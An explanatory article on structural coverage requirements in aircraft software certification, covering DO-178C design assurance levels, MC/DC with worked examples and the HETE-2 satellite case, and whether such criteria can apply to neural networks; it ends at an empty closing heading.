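# Structural coverage requirements from aircraft software and whether they can apply to neural networks

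## How aircraft software is approved, and how a neural network differs from it

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's internal structure a set of tests has exercised. Aviation regulators expect developers to measure it for software that seriously affects safety. Where a failure could destroy the aircraft, they expect a demanding version called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests show that each true-or-false condition in the code can by itself change the outcome of its decision. MC/DC suits programs whose logic an engineer has written out. A neural network gets most of its behaviour from numbers that a training algorithm has set, and the program that uses those numbers is short and repetitive. Engineers who want to use neural networks in aircraft therefore have to ask whether MC/DC is meaningful for these networks and, if not, what could replace it.

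### What a regulator approves

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same in the European Union. Neither certifies software on its own. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Software and Airborne Electronic Hardware* uses "product" to mean an aircraft, an engine or a propeller, and considers software such as an autopilot or an engine control for its effect on one of these products. A company applying for an airliner's certificate, for example, must show that the software on board is fit for its purpose.

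Developers usually show that aircraft software meets the rules by following DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued as ED-12C. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the standard is an acceptable means of compliance, meaning a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a rule has been met. It isn't mandatory, but an applicant who chooses it must satisfy every objective that applies to the software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) has matching terms, and adds that any alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it for the particular product. A developer whose neural network cannot meet one of the objectives can therefore still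 seek approval, but has to persuade the regulator that another method is as good.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that DO-178C sets objectives, describes activities that would meet them, and lists the documents and records that a developer must produce as evidence. Verification accounts for 43 of the objectives, and others concern planning, development, quality assurance and keeping track of versions. The standard contains very little about what a program should look like.

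The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows exhaustive testing of systems that perform a few functions and have few connections to other systems. Engineers may be unable to list all the states of a complex system, or the list may be too long to work through. The FAA then accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. Approval of complex software therefore rests on an argument about how people built and checked it, and testing is one part of that argument.

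### Design assurance levels

The amount of this work a developer must do depends on how bad a failure could be. Early in a project, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, which the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) describes as a systematic examination of what each aircraft function does and how it could go wrong. They consider loss of the function, malfunction, and normal responses to abnormal external conditions. They sort the results into five classes of severity, and the class determines the software's design assurance level (DAL), from A, the strictest, to E.

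| Level | Worst failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | Both pilots' primary displays give misleading pitch and roll |
| B | Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | A collision-avoidance system gives a wrong instruction, or none |
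| C | Major | Significant reduction in safety margins; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | The weather radar display misleads the crew |
| D | Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins; slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | The public address system fails |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | The passenger entertainment system fails |

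The probabilities are the FAA's for large aeroplanes, and they apply to the failure condition as a whole. The level is meant to control programming mistakes, whose rate is hard to estimate, unlike that of a part that wears out.

Most of the examples use the FAA's own classifications of severity, which determine the software level. Those for levels A and C come from its guidance on cockpit displays, *AC 25-11B* (2014), in which severity depends heavily on the rest of the cockpit. Misleading attitude information (pitch and roll) is catastrophic on both primary displays, hazardous on one, and major on the standby display alone. For level B, the FAA's *AC 20-151C* (2017) classifies a wrong or missing instruction from TCAS II, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, as a hazardous failure condition and explicitly calls for Level B software.

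The required level can also depend on the size of the aircraft. For catastrophic failures, the FAA's 2011 guidance for small aeroplanes set Level A for the primary systems of commuter aircraft, but Level C for a typical single-engine aeroplane of 6,000 pounds or less.

The same technology can therefore need different levels for different uses. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel considered three uses of the same neural network in a hypothetical camera system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. If the system only reads the signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, Level D is enough. If it can brake the aircraft when it sees a "do not enter" sign, it could be Level C, since the pilot can override it. On an aircraft with no pilot, where its readings help to steer, the level rises to B or A.

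### One requirement, from paper to test

The braking version is a convenient example of ordinary software development under DO-178C because the decision to brake needs no neural network. In the design by Dmitriev and colleagues, the system works only during taxiing and within a certain speed range. It warns the crew first and brakes only if they do not react, and the pilot can turn it off.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the high-level requirement reads: "If the crew has not reacted within three seconds of a warning, the software shall apply the brakes, provided that the aircraft is at taxi speed and the monitor is on." The designers turn this into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to work from directly. One of them might define taxi speed as a ground speed between 2 and 30 knots, and another might start a timer when the warning sounds. The programmer then writes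 something like this:

```
if (warning_age >= 3.0 && at_taxi_speed && !crew_reacted && monitor_on)
    apply_brakes();
```

Meanwhile, in requirements-based testing, a tester works from the requirement without looking at the code. The tester checks that at 15 knots the brakes come on at three seconds if the crew has not reacted, and that they stay off at 40 knots or if the crew reacts after two seconds.

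Traceability is the record of how requirements, code and tests are connected. Each requirement has an identifier, and the developer keeps links from it to the more detailed requirements below it, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. According to *Aerospace Testing International*, a trade publication, every line of code must lead back to a specific requirement, and every requirement must have a test. The links have to work in both directions, so that a reviewer can start from a requirement and check that it was implemented and tested, or start from a line of code and find the requirement it serves. If a line serves no requirement, someone has to explain why it is there.

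Lower levels require less traceability. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D, so the regulator can accept good tests of the high-level requirements without tracing them through the detailed design. Level A requires full traceability, and the tests must also achieve MC/DC on the code.

### A neural network from the beginning

The braking rule depends on recognising the sign, which is much harder to program. An engineer can define taxi speed, but would struggle to list the conditions on pixel brightness that describe a "do not enter" sign from every distance and angle. A neural network instead learns to recognise the sign from examples.

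Its basic unit, the neuron, is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes some input numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then passes this weighted sum through an activation function. A common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

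A neuron only adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then applies a function such as ReLU or tanh to the sum. With weights 2 and −3, a bias of −0.1, and inputs 0.6 and 0.2, the sum is 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. ReLU gives 0.5 and tanh gives about 0.46. If the second input rises to 0.5, the sum drops to −0.4, for which ReLU gives 0 and tanh gives about −0.38.

A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the activation function, each output would be a single weighted sum of the inputs, however many layers the network had. In the runway-sign system, the input is a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. A neuron connected to all of them would need as many weights. Networks for images are usually convolutional, which means they use fewer weights by connecting each neuron to a small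 patch and reusing the same weights across the picture. The last layer produces the answer, which here is the type of each sign and a box showing where it is.

The weights come from training, and no one chooses their values individually. The developer collects examples with known answers, runs them through the network and measures the error with a formula called the loss. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times. Dmitriev and colleagues used 500 labelled pictures from a flight simulator, with 55% for training, 30% for testing and the remaining 15% for checking progress and tuning the settings. The network reached an average precision above 99% on that last group.

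When training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights. The architecture (how many layers, of what kind, connected how) and the frozen weights together make up the trained model. The aircraft runs the inference code, an ordinary program that reads the weights, does the multiplications and additions and produces the output. A network can continue learning in service, but *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), from a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to networks that do not. That restriction makes approval easier because the model in service is the same one that was tested.

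### Where the trail stops

In ordinary software an engineer writes the logic; in a network the logic lies in numbers that nobody wrote.

The runway-sign study shows how this affects traceability. One system requirement is to recognise a sign less than 75 metres away. The designers translated distance into size on the picture, so the network must recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. This is normal engineering, and the developer can also use the pixel range to choose pictures for the training and test sets. The next step should be to trace the requirement to the part of the program that recognises a sign 10 pixels high. But no such part exists, because the inference code does the same arithmetic for a sign as for a patch of grass.

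Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to link the values of the weights to specific functions, because people generally cannot interpret a trained model. They assume this without testing it, though it is plausible. Redman and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of the standards, which require explicitly specified behaviour that can be traced down to the source code. A network that recognises signs has no explicit specification of how to recognise one.

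For the least critical uses, Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained model as a set of low-level requirements from which a programmer writes the inference code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the developer need not trace the weights to anything. They conclude that a network could meet all the existing Level D objectives. From Level C upwards, the developer has to trace requirements through the weights, so the proposal no longer helps. Standards committees and regulators have been working on separate guidance for machine learning.

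If one cannot read the logic, it becomes more important to say exactly where it is supposed to work. The operational design domain (ODD), a term familiar from the car industry, is the stated set of conditions, as ranges of parameters, in which a learned component is meant to operate. For the sign reader it would include normal lighting, clear visibility, a distance of under 75 metres and an angle of no more than 20 degrees to either side. (Dmitriev and colleagues picked the numbers arbitrarily, but a real system would have a list of the same kind.)

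The sign reader also has a single job, which its developers knew before they collected any pictures. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, learns from broad data, and people use it for many tasks its developers did not specify in advance.

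## What modified condition/decision coverage requires

A decision is a true-or-false expression, and a condition is one of the indivisible true-or-false parts within it. The braking rule in the runway example is a single decision. Its four conditions, joined by "and", concern the age of the warning, the aircraft's speed, the crew's reaction and the monitor. DO-178C has three criteria for how thoroughly tests must exercise such code, all of which were already in its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of software specialists from the American, European and Canadian authorities, explained them in *What is a "Decision" in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2002):

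- Statement coverage: the tests run every statement in the program at least once.
- Decision coverage: the tests use every point of entry and exit at least once, and every decision comes out both true and false.
- MC/DC: the tests achieve decision coverage, every condition takes both values, and the tests show that each condition independently affects the outcome of its decision.

One test is enough for statement coverage of the braking rule. In that test, the aircraft taxis at 15 knots with the monitor on, the crew ignores the warning for three seconds, and the brakes come on. A program that always braked would also pass. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) quotes the software-testing author Glenford Myers, who called statement coverage "so weak that it is generally considered useless".

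Decision coverage requires a second test in which the brakes stay off, for example at 40 knots. But if the programmer had forgotten the monitor condition, both tests would still pass, and the aircraft would brake for a pilot who had turned the system off. Requiring every condition to take both values doesn't help much either. Two tests can do that, one with every condition in favour of braking and one with every condition against it, and both would pass even if the programmer had written "or" instead of "and" everywhere.

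For MC/DC, the tester starts from the case where the brakes come on and changes one condition at a time: the warning is only 2.9 seconds old, the speed is 40 knots, the crew has reacted, or the monitor is off. The brakes must stay off in all four cases. Together with the starting case, these tests would expose any forgotten condition. The tests described earlier for this requirement never turned the monitor off, so they would not satisfy MC/DC.

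The design assurance level determines which criteria apply:

| Level | Statement coverage | Decision coverage | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Required | Required | Required |
| B | Required | Required | Not required |
| C | Required | Not required | Not required |
| D | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| E | Not required | Not required | Not required |

If the braking function is Level C, the single test at 15 knots therefore covers its structure, although the developer must still test every requirement. At Level A, the developer must also separately verify any machine code that the compiler adds and that the developer cannot trace to the source code, according to *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025) by the testing-tool company LDRA.

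### A worked example

The tests for the decision (A and B) or C are a little harder to find than those for the braking rule, which uses only "and". Its three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for MC/DC: TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT, where the letters give the values of A, B and C in that order.

| Condition | Outcome true | Outcome false | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TTF | FTF | B true, C false |
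| B | TTF | TFF | A true, C false |
| C | TFT | TFF | A true, B false |

Engineers call the two tests in each row an independence pair. The fixed conditions must have values that let the remaining condition change the outcome. For example, A can affect the outcome only when B is true and C is false. If B is false, "A and B" is false whatever A is, and if C is true, the whole decision is true whatever A is.

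The four tests leave out half of the eight combinations, so they can miss some mistakes. For example, if the programmer wrote "exclusive or" (true when exactly one side is true) instead of "or", the program would go wrong only at TTT, which is not one of the tests.

In *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, Chilenski (2001) defines an error as a program that computes the wrong true-or-false function. Three inputs allow 256 functions, and all but one are wrong. The four tests expose 240 of the 255 wrong functions, or 94%, while a pair of tests chosen for decision coverage exposes 192, or 75%. Programmers don't make all 255 mistakes equally often, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how much the extra tests help.

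Tests that satisfy MC/DC can also miss a wrong number in the code. Hayhurst and colleagues consider a requirement to check whether x is at most 5,000. Tests with x at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed 500. MC/DC doesn't require testing values just below, exactly at and just above the limit, which Hayhurst and colleagues say good requirements-based testing should do.

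### Why n conditions usually need n + 1 tests

A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ input combinations, so each extra condition doubles the number of tests needed for exhaustive testing. MC/DC usually adds only one test per extra condition, because the pairs can share tests. In the example, TTF belongs to the pairs for both A and B, and TFF belongs to the pairs for both B and C.

When only one condition changes in each pair, n + 1 is also the minimum. Each test can be drawn as a dot, with a line joining the two tests in each condition's pair. This gives n lines, one for each condition. The lines cannot form a loop, because going round it would change each condition on the loop only once, and a condition that changes once cannot end at its starting value. Lines that form no loops always connect at least one more dot than there are lines, so there must be at least n + 1 tests.

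This minimum is achievable whenever no condition appears twice in the decision. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases* (Lee, 2025) gives a procedure that builds the n + 1 tests without listing all 2ⁿ combinations. The procedure worked on all 25 decisions tested, 15 of them from the specification of the collision-avoidance system TCAS II.

For the longest decisions in real aircraft software, MC/DC requires far fewer tests than trying every combination of conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues give figures for 20,256 true-or-false expressions from five Level A avionics units. About 81% had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage. Only 296 had more than five conditions, but two had at least 36. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while the 37 tests for MC/DC would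 take less than half a second.

### Where the criterion came from

MC/DC probably began as a practice at Boeing, though the published evidence is thin. DO-178A, the predecessor of DO-178B, called for structural testing without defining what kind. Hayhurst and colleagues repeat a legend that some people wanted Level A developers to test every combination of conditions in every decision. DO-178B, published in December 1992, required MC/DC instead.

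Two years later, Chilenski and Miller (1994) published one of the first papers on the criterion, *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*. They explained that the criterion met a need for extensive testing of complex logic in safety-critical software. Chilenski worked at Boeing and Miller at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. They attribute some of the difficulty to a lack of published information. The 2001 NASA tutorial, by four authors from NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the FAA, was meant to help with this.

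### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

DO-178B said that a tester shows a condition's independent effect by changing only that condition and holding all the others fixed. Engineers call this unique-cause MC/DC. If F is the decision and x and y are two tests, they form a unique-cause pair for condition i when:

xᵢ ≠ yᵢ, F(x) ≠ F(y), and xⱼ = yⱼ for every other condition j

Masking MC/DC lets the other conditions change too, as long as they have no influence on the result. A false input to "and" masks the other input, since the result is false either way, and a true input to "or" does the same. Chilenski defines masking with the Boolean difference, which is true when flipping condition i alone would change the outcome:

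δF(x)/δxᵢ = F(x) ⊕ F(x with condition i flipped)

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or. Two tests x and y form a masking pair when xᵢ ≠ yᵢ, F(x) ≠ F(y), and the Boolean difference is true for both.

In (A and B) or C, for example, TFF and FTT form a masking pair for C. All three conditions change, but "A and B" is false in both tests, so only C can have changed the outcome. C affects the outcome whenever "A and B" is false, which happens for three combinations of A and B. Unique-cause MC/DC requires both tests to use the same one of these combinations, which gives three possible pairs, while masking MC/DC lets each test use any of them, which gives nine.

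This freedom can reduce the number of tests. For (A or B) and (C or D), unique-cause MC/DC needs at least five tests, while masking MC/DC can be met with four, such as FFTF, TFTF, FTFT and TFFF.

In February 2001, a paper presented to CAST argued that regulators should accept masking, and the members at the meeting agreed. Hayhurst and colleagues reprint a revised version of the paper, later known as CAST-6. It argues that masking guarantees the same minimum tests of each "and" and "or" as the unique-cause form. Masking also works for some decisions where unique-cause MC/DC is impossible, and gives developers more test pairs to choose from. Its disadvantage is that someone has to analyse the decision's logic to check that the other conditions do not affect the outcome. According to the paper, DO-178B described only the unique-cause form because research on masking was still going on when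 the committee wrote it.

Chilenski compared the forms on expressions from the five avionics units and on others with deliberately inserted errors, and found that they caught almost the same number of errors. He concluded that masking should be the preferred form. The CAST paper was more cautious about this evidence, because other engineers and academics had not reviewed it and such comparisons are partly subjective. It based its argument mainly on the tests of each operator, which follow from the definitions.

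DO-178C later expanded the definition to let testers hold fixed only those other conditions that could affect the outcome. The wording could still confuse readers. Holloway (2018), an engineer at NASA, complained in *MC/DC coverage assumptions*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, that the committee had kept poor definitions in the standard and put the clear explanation in a companion document, DO-248C.

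### Repeated conditions and short circuits

The decision (A and B) or (A and C) has three inputs but four conditions, because DO-178B counts each appearance of A separately. A tester cannot change the first A while holding the second fixed, so unique-cause MC/DC is impossible for this decision.

Masking solves the problem. When B is true and C is false, "A and C" is false whatever the value of A, so the tests TTF and FTF show the effect of the first A alone. When B is false and C is true, TFT and FFT do the same for the second A.

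Chilenski found that 62,440 of the 64,594 functions that depend on all four of their inputs cannot be written without repeating a condition. Programmers rarely need such functions in practice. Lee points out that only 70 of the 20,256 expressions from the avionics units were of this kind, and argues that unique-cause MC/DC therefore deserves more attention.

Conditions can also depend on each other without being identical. In (X = 0 and A) or (X ≠ 0 and B), changing whether X equals zero always changes two conditions at once. Some combinations of condition values may also be physically impossible. *EQ-Robin* (2025) gives a decision with five conditions and a minimal set of six tests, one of which describes a situation that cannot occur. Without that test, the set has no pair for one of the conditions, and the tester has to look for another pair.

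Short-circuit evaluation is easier to deal with. In the programming language C, the computer checks conditions joined by && ("and") from left to right and stops at the first false one. If the warning in the braking example is less than three seconds old, the program never checks the speed. Hayhurst and colleagues let the tester give unchecked conditions any value, since they cannot affect the outcome. The four conditions still need five tests, one for each condition where checking can stop and one in which all four are true and the program brakes. For a simple chain of "and"s, these tests cover every possible sequence of checks. They are valid only if the compiler keeps to this order, even when it optimises the code.

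### Splitting a decision

A programmer can make MC/DC much easier to achieve by rewriting one complex decision as several simple ones. Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, compare two programs that do the same thing. With shorter names, they are:

```
Z = (A or B) and C        // one decision

X = A or B                // the same logic, split in two
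Z = X and C
```

The tests TFF, FTF, FFT and TTT achieve MC/DC for the split version. The first three show the effects of A and B on X, and the last three show the effects of X and C on Z. These tests are inadequate for the single decision, because C is false in both tests where A and B differ, which makes the final outcome false whatever X is.

This matters if the programmer has made a mistake. If the first operator should have been "and", for example, all four tests would still give the expected values of Z. Tests that achieve MC/DC for the single decision must include TFT, which would expose the mistake.

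CAST had already addressed one version of this problem. Some developers counted only branch points, such as "if" statements, as decisions, so they could calculate X and Z beforehand and write "if Z", which left a single condition to test. CAST recommended counting every true-or-false expression as a decision, wherever it appears, and said that MC/DC would then cover the logic however the programmer distributed it. But both lines of the split program count as decisions under CAST's rule, and the tests still miss the mistake. Hayhurst and colleagues had warned a year earlier that covering each part of the logic does not always cover the whole.

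The loophole exists under both masking and unique-cause MC/DC, although Lee attributes it to the flexibility of masking. Splitting produces decisions with only one operator, and the two forms are identical for such decisions.

Rajan and colleagues measured the effect on six avionics systems, including flight guidance and cockpit display software. They generated tests that achieved the maximum possible MC/DC on the split programs, then ran them on versions with the decisions put back together. Coverage fell by 29.5% on average, and in one case from 100% to 13.6%.

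A larger experiment in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) used four avionics systems and also counted how many deliberately inserted faults the tests found. Tests generated from the split programs reached 13% to 68% MC/DC on the recombined programs, and found 18% to 99% fewer faults than tests generated from the recombined programs. However, the recombined programs needed from just over twice to almost seventeen times as many tests as the split ones.

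In both experiments, a computer generated the tests from the code. Engineers following DO-178C write tests from the requirements, and these may exercise combinations that a generator would skip, so the loss on a real project could be smaller. Programmers still have an incentive to split decisions because it saves money, and they often have other good reasons, such as making the code easier to read. Gay and colleagues recommend that developers write the program however they like but measure MC/DC on a version with the decisions recombined.

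## Why certification demands structural coverage

A team could test a program thoroughly against its requirements without ever looking at the code. From Level C upwards, DO-178C also makes the team measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The reasoning has four premises:

1. Testers write the tests from the requirements.
2. Programmers write the code to meet the same requirements.
3. If the tests check every requirement and part of the code still goes unexercised, the gap points to a missing test, a missing requirement, dead code, deactivated code or unintended behaviour.
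4. Engineers can trace each gap to its cause and resolve it.

| Cause of the gap | What has happened | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A requirement calls for the code, but the testers overlooked a case | Write the test from the requirement |
| Missing requirement | A programmer made a sensible decision that nobody wrote down | Add the requirement, then test it |
| Dead code | A mistake left code that serves no requirement and can never run in service | Remove it |
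| Deactivated code | The code is there on purpose but should not run in this configuration, for example because it supports equipment that this aircraft lacks | Show that it cannot run by accident |
| Unintended behaviour | The code can run in service and does something that no requirement asks for | Correct or remove it |

At Level A, a coverage gap can be as small as one condition whose effect no test has shown. LDRA describes closing the gaps as repeating review, analysis and verification, because adding a requirement or deleting a function changes what the tests have to cover.

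Programmers don't always keep to the second premise. In Chilenski's experience, the most common cause of poor coverage was an undocumented design or coding decision. Such a decision should have become a low-level requirement, and a tester would then have written a test for it.

Gaps can also appear when the requirements are complete and the program is correct. Chilenski's example is a program that takes three lengths and reports whether they form a triangle and, if so, whether it is equilateral, isosceles or scalene. One programmer checks that the triangle is possible before working out its type. Another works out the type first, then has a separate check for each type that the triangle is possible. A single test with an impossible triangle, such as 1, 2, 5, exercises the only check in the first program but just one of three in the second. A tester who sees only the requirements cannot tell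 which program is being tested.

### An uncovered branch on a satellite

*An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (2000) describes several real gaps and what caused them. Dupuy and Leveson tested the attitude control software of HETE-2, a NASA satellite built at MIT to study gamma-ray bursts. The software, about 6,000 lines of C, keeps the satellite pointing the right way, and a failure could end the mission. They followed the DO-178B process for Level A, except that they ran the tests on a workstation instead of the satellite's own computer.

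HETE-2 unfolds four solar paddles after launch. This changes how its mass is distributed and so how it turns when the software applies a force. The software therefore stores two sets of numbers, called inertia matrices, and chooses between them. Slightly simplified, the code was:

```
if (paddles_deployed == 1)
    use I_deployed;
else
    use I_stowed;
```

The tests written from the specification found no errors, but coverage analysis showed that the program had never taken the first branch, even in simulations where the paddles were out.

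The cause was an old design change. The variable had been 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. The developers later decided to monitor each paddle separately and gave the variable four bits, one per paddle, so its value with all four deployed became 15. Several places in the code still compared it with 1, which now meant only one paddle was deployed. So when all the paddles were deployed, the software used the matrix for a satellite with its paddles stowed. The two matrices are not very different, so the simulated satellite behaved almost correctly.

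This gap was a case of unintended behaviour. The fix is to compare the variable with 15 and rerun the tests, which should now take the first branch.

The same variable blocked a branch that would have switched the satellite from its third operating mode straight to its ninth if the cameras were tracking and the paddles were out. The specification didn't mention this branch, so no one testing from it would have looked for the branch. Correcting the variable would make the branch reachable, but someone would still have to decide whether the satellite should switch modes this way, and then either write the requirement or delete the code.

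Other gaps on HETE-2 had simpler causes. The testers forgot the case where the satellite enters one of its modes with the paddles already out. A function that limited the strength of the magnetic coils was never called, and was unnecessary because another function did the same job. Checks for an implausible battery-bus voltage and for a clock that jumps backwards were in the code but not in the specification.

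### A check on the testing

DO-178C treats structural coverage as an analysis of existing tests. Holloway writes in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that people who say Level A software needs "MC/DC testing" are either speaking loosely or don't know what they are talking about. If the requirements-based tests already achieve the required coverage, the developer doesn't need to write more.

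The paddle error shows why the order matters. A tester who wanted only to cover the first branch could read the code, set the variable to 1 and confirm that the program chose the matrix for deployed paddles. The test would pass and raise coverage without revealing the error. Chilenski warned against this because a test written from the code shows only how the system actually behaves. A team that falls short of full coverage should improve the way it derives tests from the requirements and find out why its usual methods missed the case. Chilenski considered this the main use of coverage, ahead of finding errors in the product.

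The argument from the four premises also works in only one direction, because unexercised code is a reason to look for a problem, but exercised code can still be wrong. On HETE-2, the requirements-based tests found a threshold a thousand times too large, and a timer that could take a negative value and let the satellite change mode too early. Other tests could have fully covered both pieces of code without exposing either mistake. DO-248C, the companion document to DO-178C, accordingly describes structural coverage as supporting a demonstration that unintended functions are absent, which is a weaker claim than proving their absence.

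### What coverage contributes to the whole argument

DO-178C lists what developers must achieve but seldom explains why that is enough. Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to recover the missing reasoning for the FAA in *Explicate '78*, which rewrites the standard as an assurance case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property). They kept as close as they could to the standard's wording, and a former FAA chief scientist for software reviewed drafts.

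In their reconstruction, the main argument that software is acceptably safe is that its high-level requirements correctly develop the system requirements given to it, and that the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. A separate confidence argument gives reasons to believe the evidence for the main argument. It covers planning, verification, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator.

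Structural coverage belongs to the part of the confidence argument that deals with verifying the results of verification. Holloway and Graydon found that every difference between Levels A and B, including the requirement for MC/DC, concerned confidence. The main argument is the same at both levels, but the developer has to give stronger grounds for believing it at Level A.

Most of the assurance therefore comes from other evidence. Reviewers check that the requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable. Tests show that the program meets them and copes with abnormal inputs. Version control ensures that the program on the aircraft is the tested version. Above all, DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to identify the hazards, set the software level and supply the right system requirements. Holloway and Graydon point out that if those requirements are bad, a developer who follows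 the standard may just implement them correctly. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for example, the flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, as its design allowed. Full coverage of that code would not have revealed the problem.

The reconstruction also showed that the standard contains little explanation of its choice of coverage criteria. In the official rationale, which Holloway quotes, the committee "deemed satisfactory" statement coverage for Level C and considered decision coverage sufficient for Level B. The rationale is more detailed on MC/DC, which engineers on three aircraft programmes had adapted from a hardware logic testing method for showing that each term of an expression could affect the result. The committee adopted this method as a compromise, since trying every combination was impractical. Holloway and Graydon add that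 the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about the reasons for them or the levels they should apply to. The case for requiring MC/DC at Level A but not at Level B thus began as engineering judgement, and experimental support for it has to come from elsewhere.

### What the extra tests found on HETE-2

Companies that complain about the cost of MC/DC rarely publish their test results, so Dupuy and Leveson used the HETE-2 software to measure the cost and the benefit. They tested each of the software's ten modes against the specification in a simulator. They then measured MC/DC coverage and wrote more tests to cover what the first set had missed.

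Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Most of the new tests showed that the software was correct, but some found errors. One test selected an incorrect magnetometer value, and the program crashed because the code for handling it used an uninitialized pointer. Another test showed that a fault in one sun sensor made the software ignore all of them, which was reasonable for a brief interruption but not for a permanent failure.

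Much of the code the first tests missed handled errors of this kind. Such code is hard to reach by testing normal functions, and a failure there could be serious, so these findings are a good argument for measuring coverage.

These findings are a weaker argument for MC/DC. One problem was found only because MC/DC required a test of the second condition in a decision, and it would have done no damage. Decision coverage would have been enough to expose the paddle error, though Dupuy and Leveson thought this was luck, because the expression happened to contain an "or" where a similar one had an "and". MC/DC took little more effort than decision coverage, but only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition, and the two criteria are identical for the rest.

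HETE-2 was also a single project, and no second team spent the same extra time on more requirements-based tests. Such tests might also have found some of the errors.

### Better tests or just more of them?

Chilenski's figures for the share of wrong true-or-false functions that tests expose raise the same doubt. For m different tests of one decision, the share is roughly:

1 − 2⁻ᵐ

Each additional test halves the number of wrong functions that go undetected. A single test, the minimum for statement coverage, exposes about half of them. A decision with nine conditions needs ten tests for unique-cause MC/DC, which expose about 99.9%. Any other ten tests would expose the same share, because the share depends only on the number of tests. Chilenski acknowledged that nobody knew whether tests chosen for MC/DC would find more real errors than the same number chosen at random.

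The formula is also relevant to the choice between the two forms of MC/DC. In theory, masking MC/DC can need as few as 2√n tests, rounded up, for n conditions. For 76 conditions, that is 18 tests instead of 77, and fewer tests expose fewer errors. But when Chilenski looked for the smallest possible set of tests for each of about 20,000 of the avionics expressions, masking allowed fewer than n + 1 tests for only 85.

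*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) examined the effect of the number of tests on a much larger scale. The researchers assembled 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and measured how many artificial faults each set detected. Coverage had a moderate to high correlation with the number of faults detected, but the correlation was usually low to moderate among sets with the same number of tests. Stronger coverage criteria were no more informative than weaker ones. The researchers concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested parts of a program but should not be a quality target.

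Other researchers questioned whether this was the right comparison. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, points out that developers usually judge one set of tests rather than compare several for the same program. Across many open-source projects, statement coverage was the best predictor of how many artificial faults a project's tests would catch, ahead of branch and path coverage. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), who included Holmes, later argued that researchers should not treat the number of tests as a confounding variable, or hold it fixed artificially. This seems right for a developer deciding whether to pursue coverage, because people usually raise coverage by adding tests, and fixing the number removes much of the benefit.

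The dispute matters less for the choice between criteria. In both 2014 studies, simple statement coverage did at least as well as more demanding measures. Neither study used avionics software, but their results don't support the idea that a stricter criterion automatically means better tests.

### Tests written to satisfy the criterion

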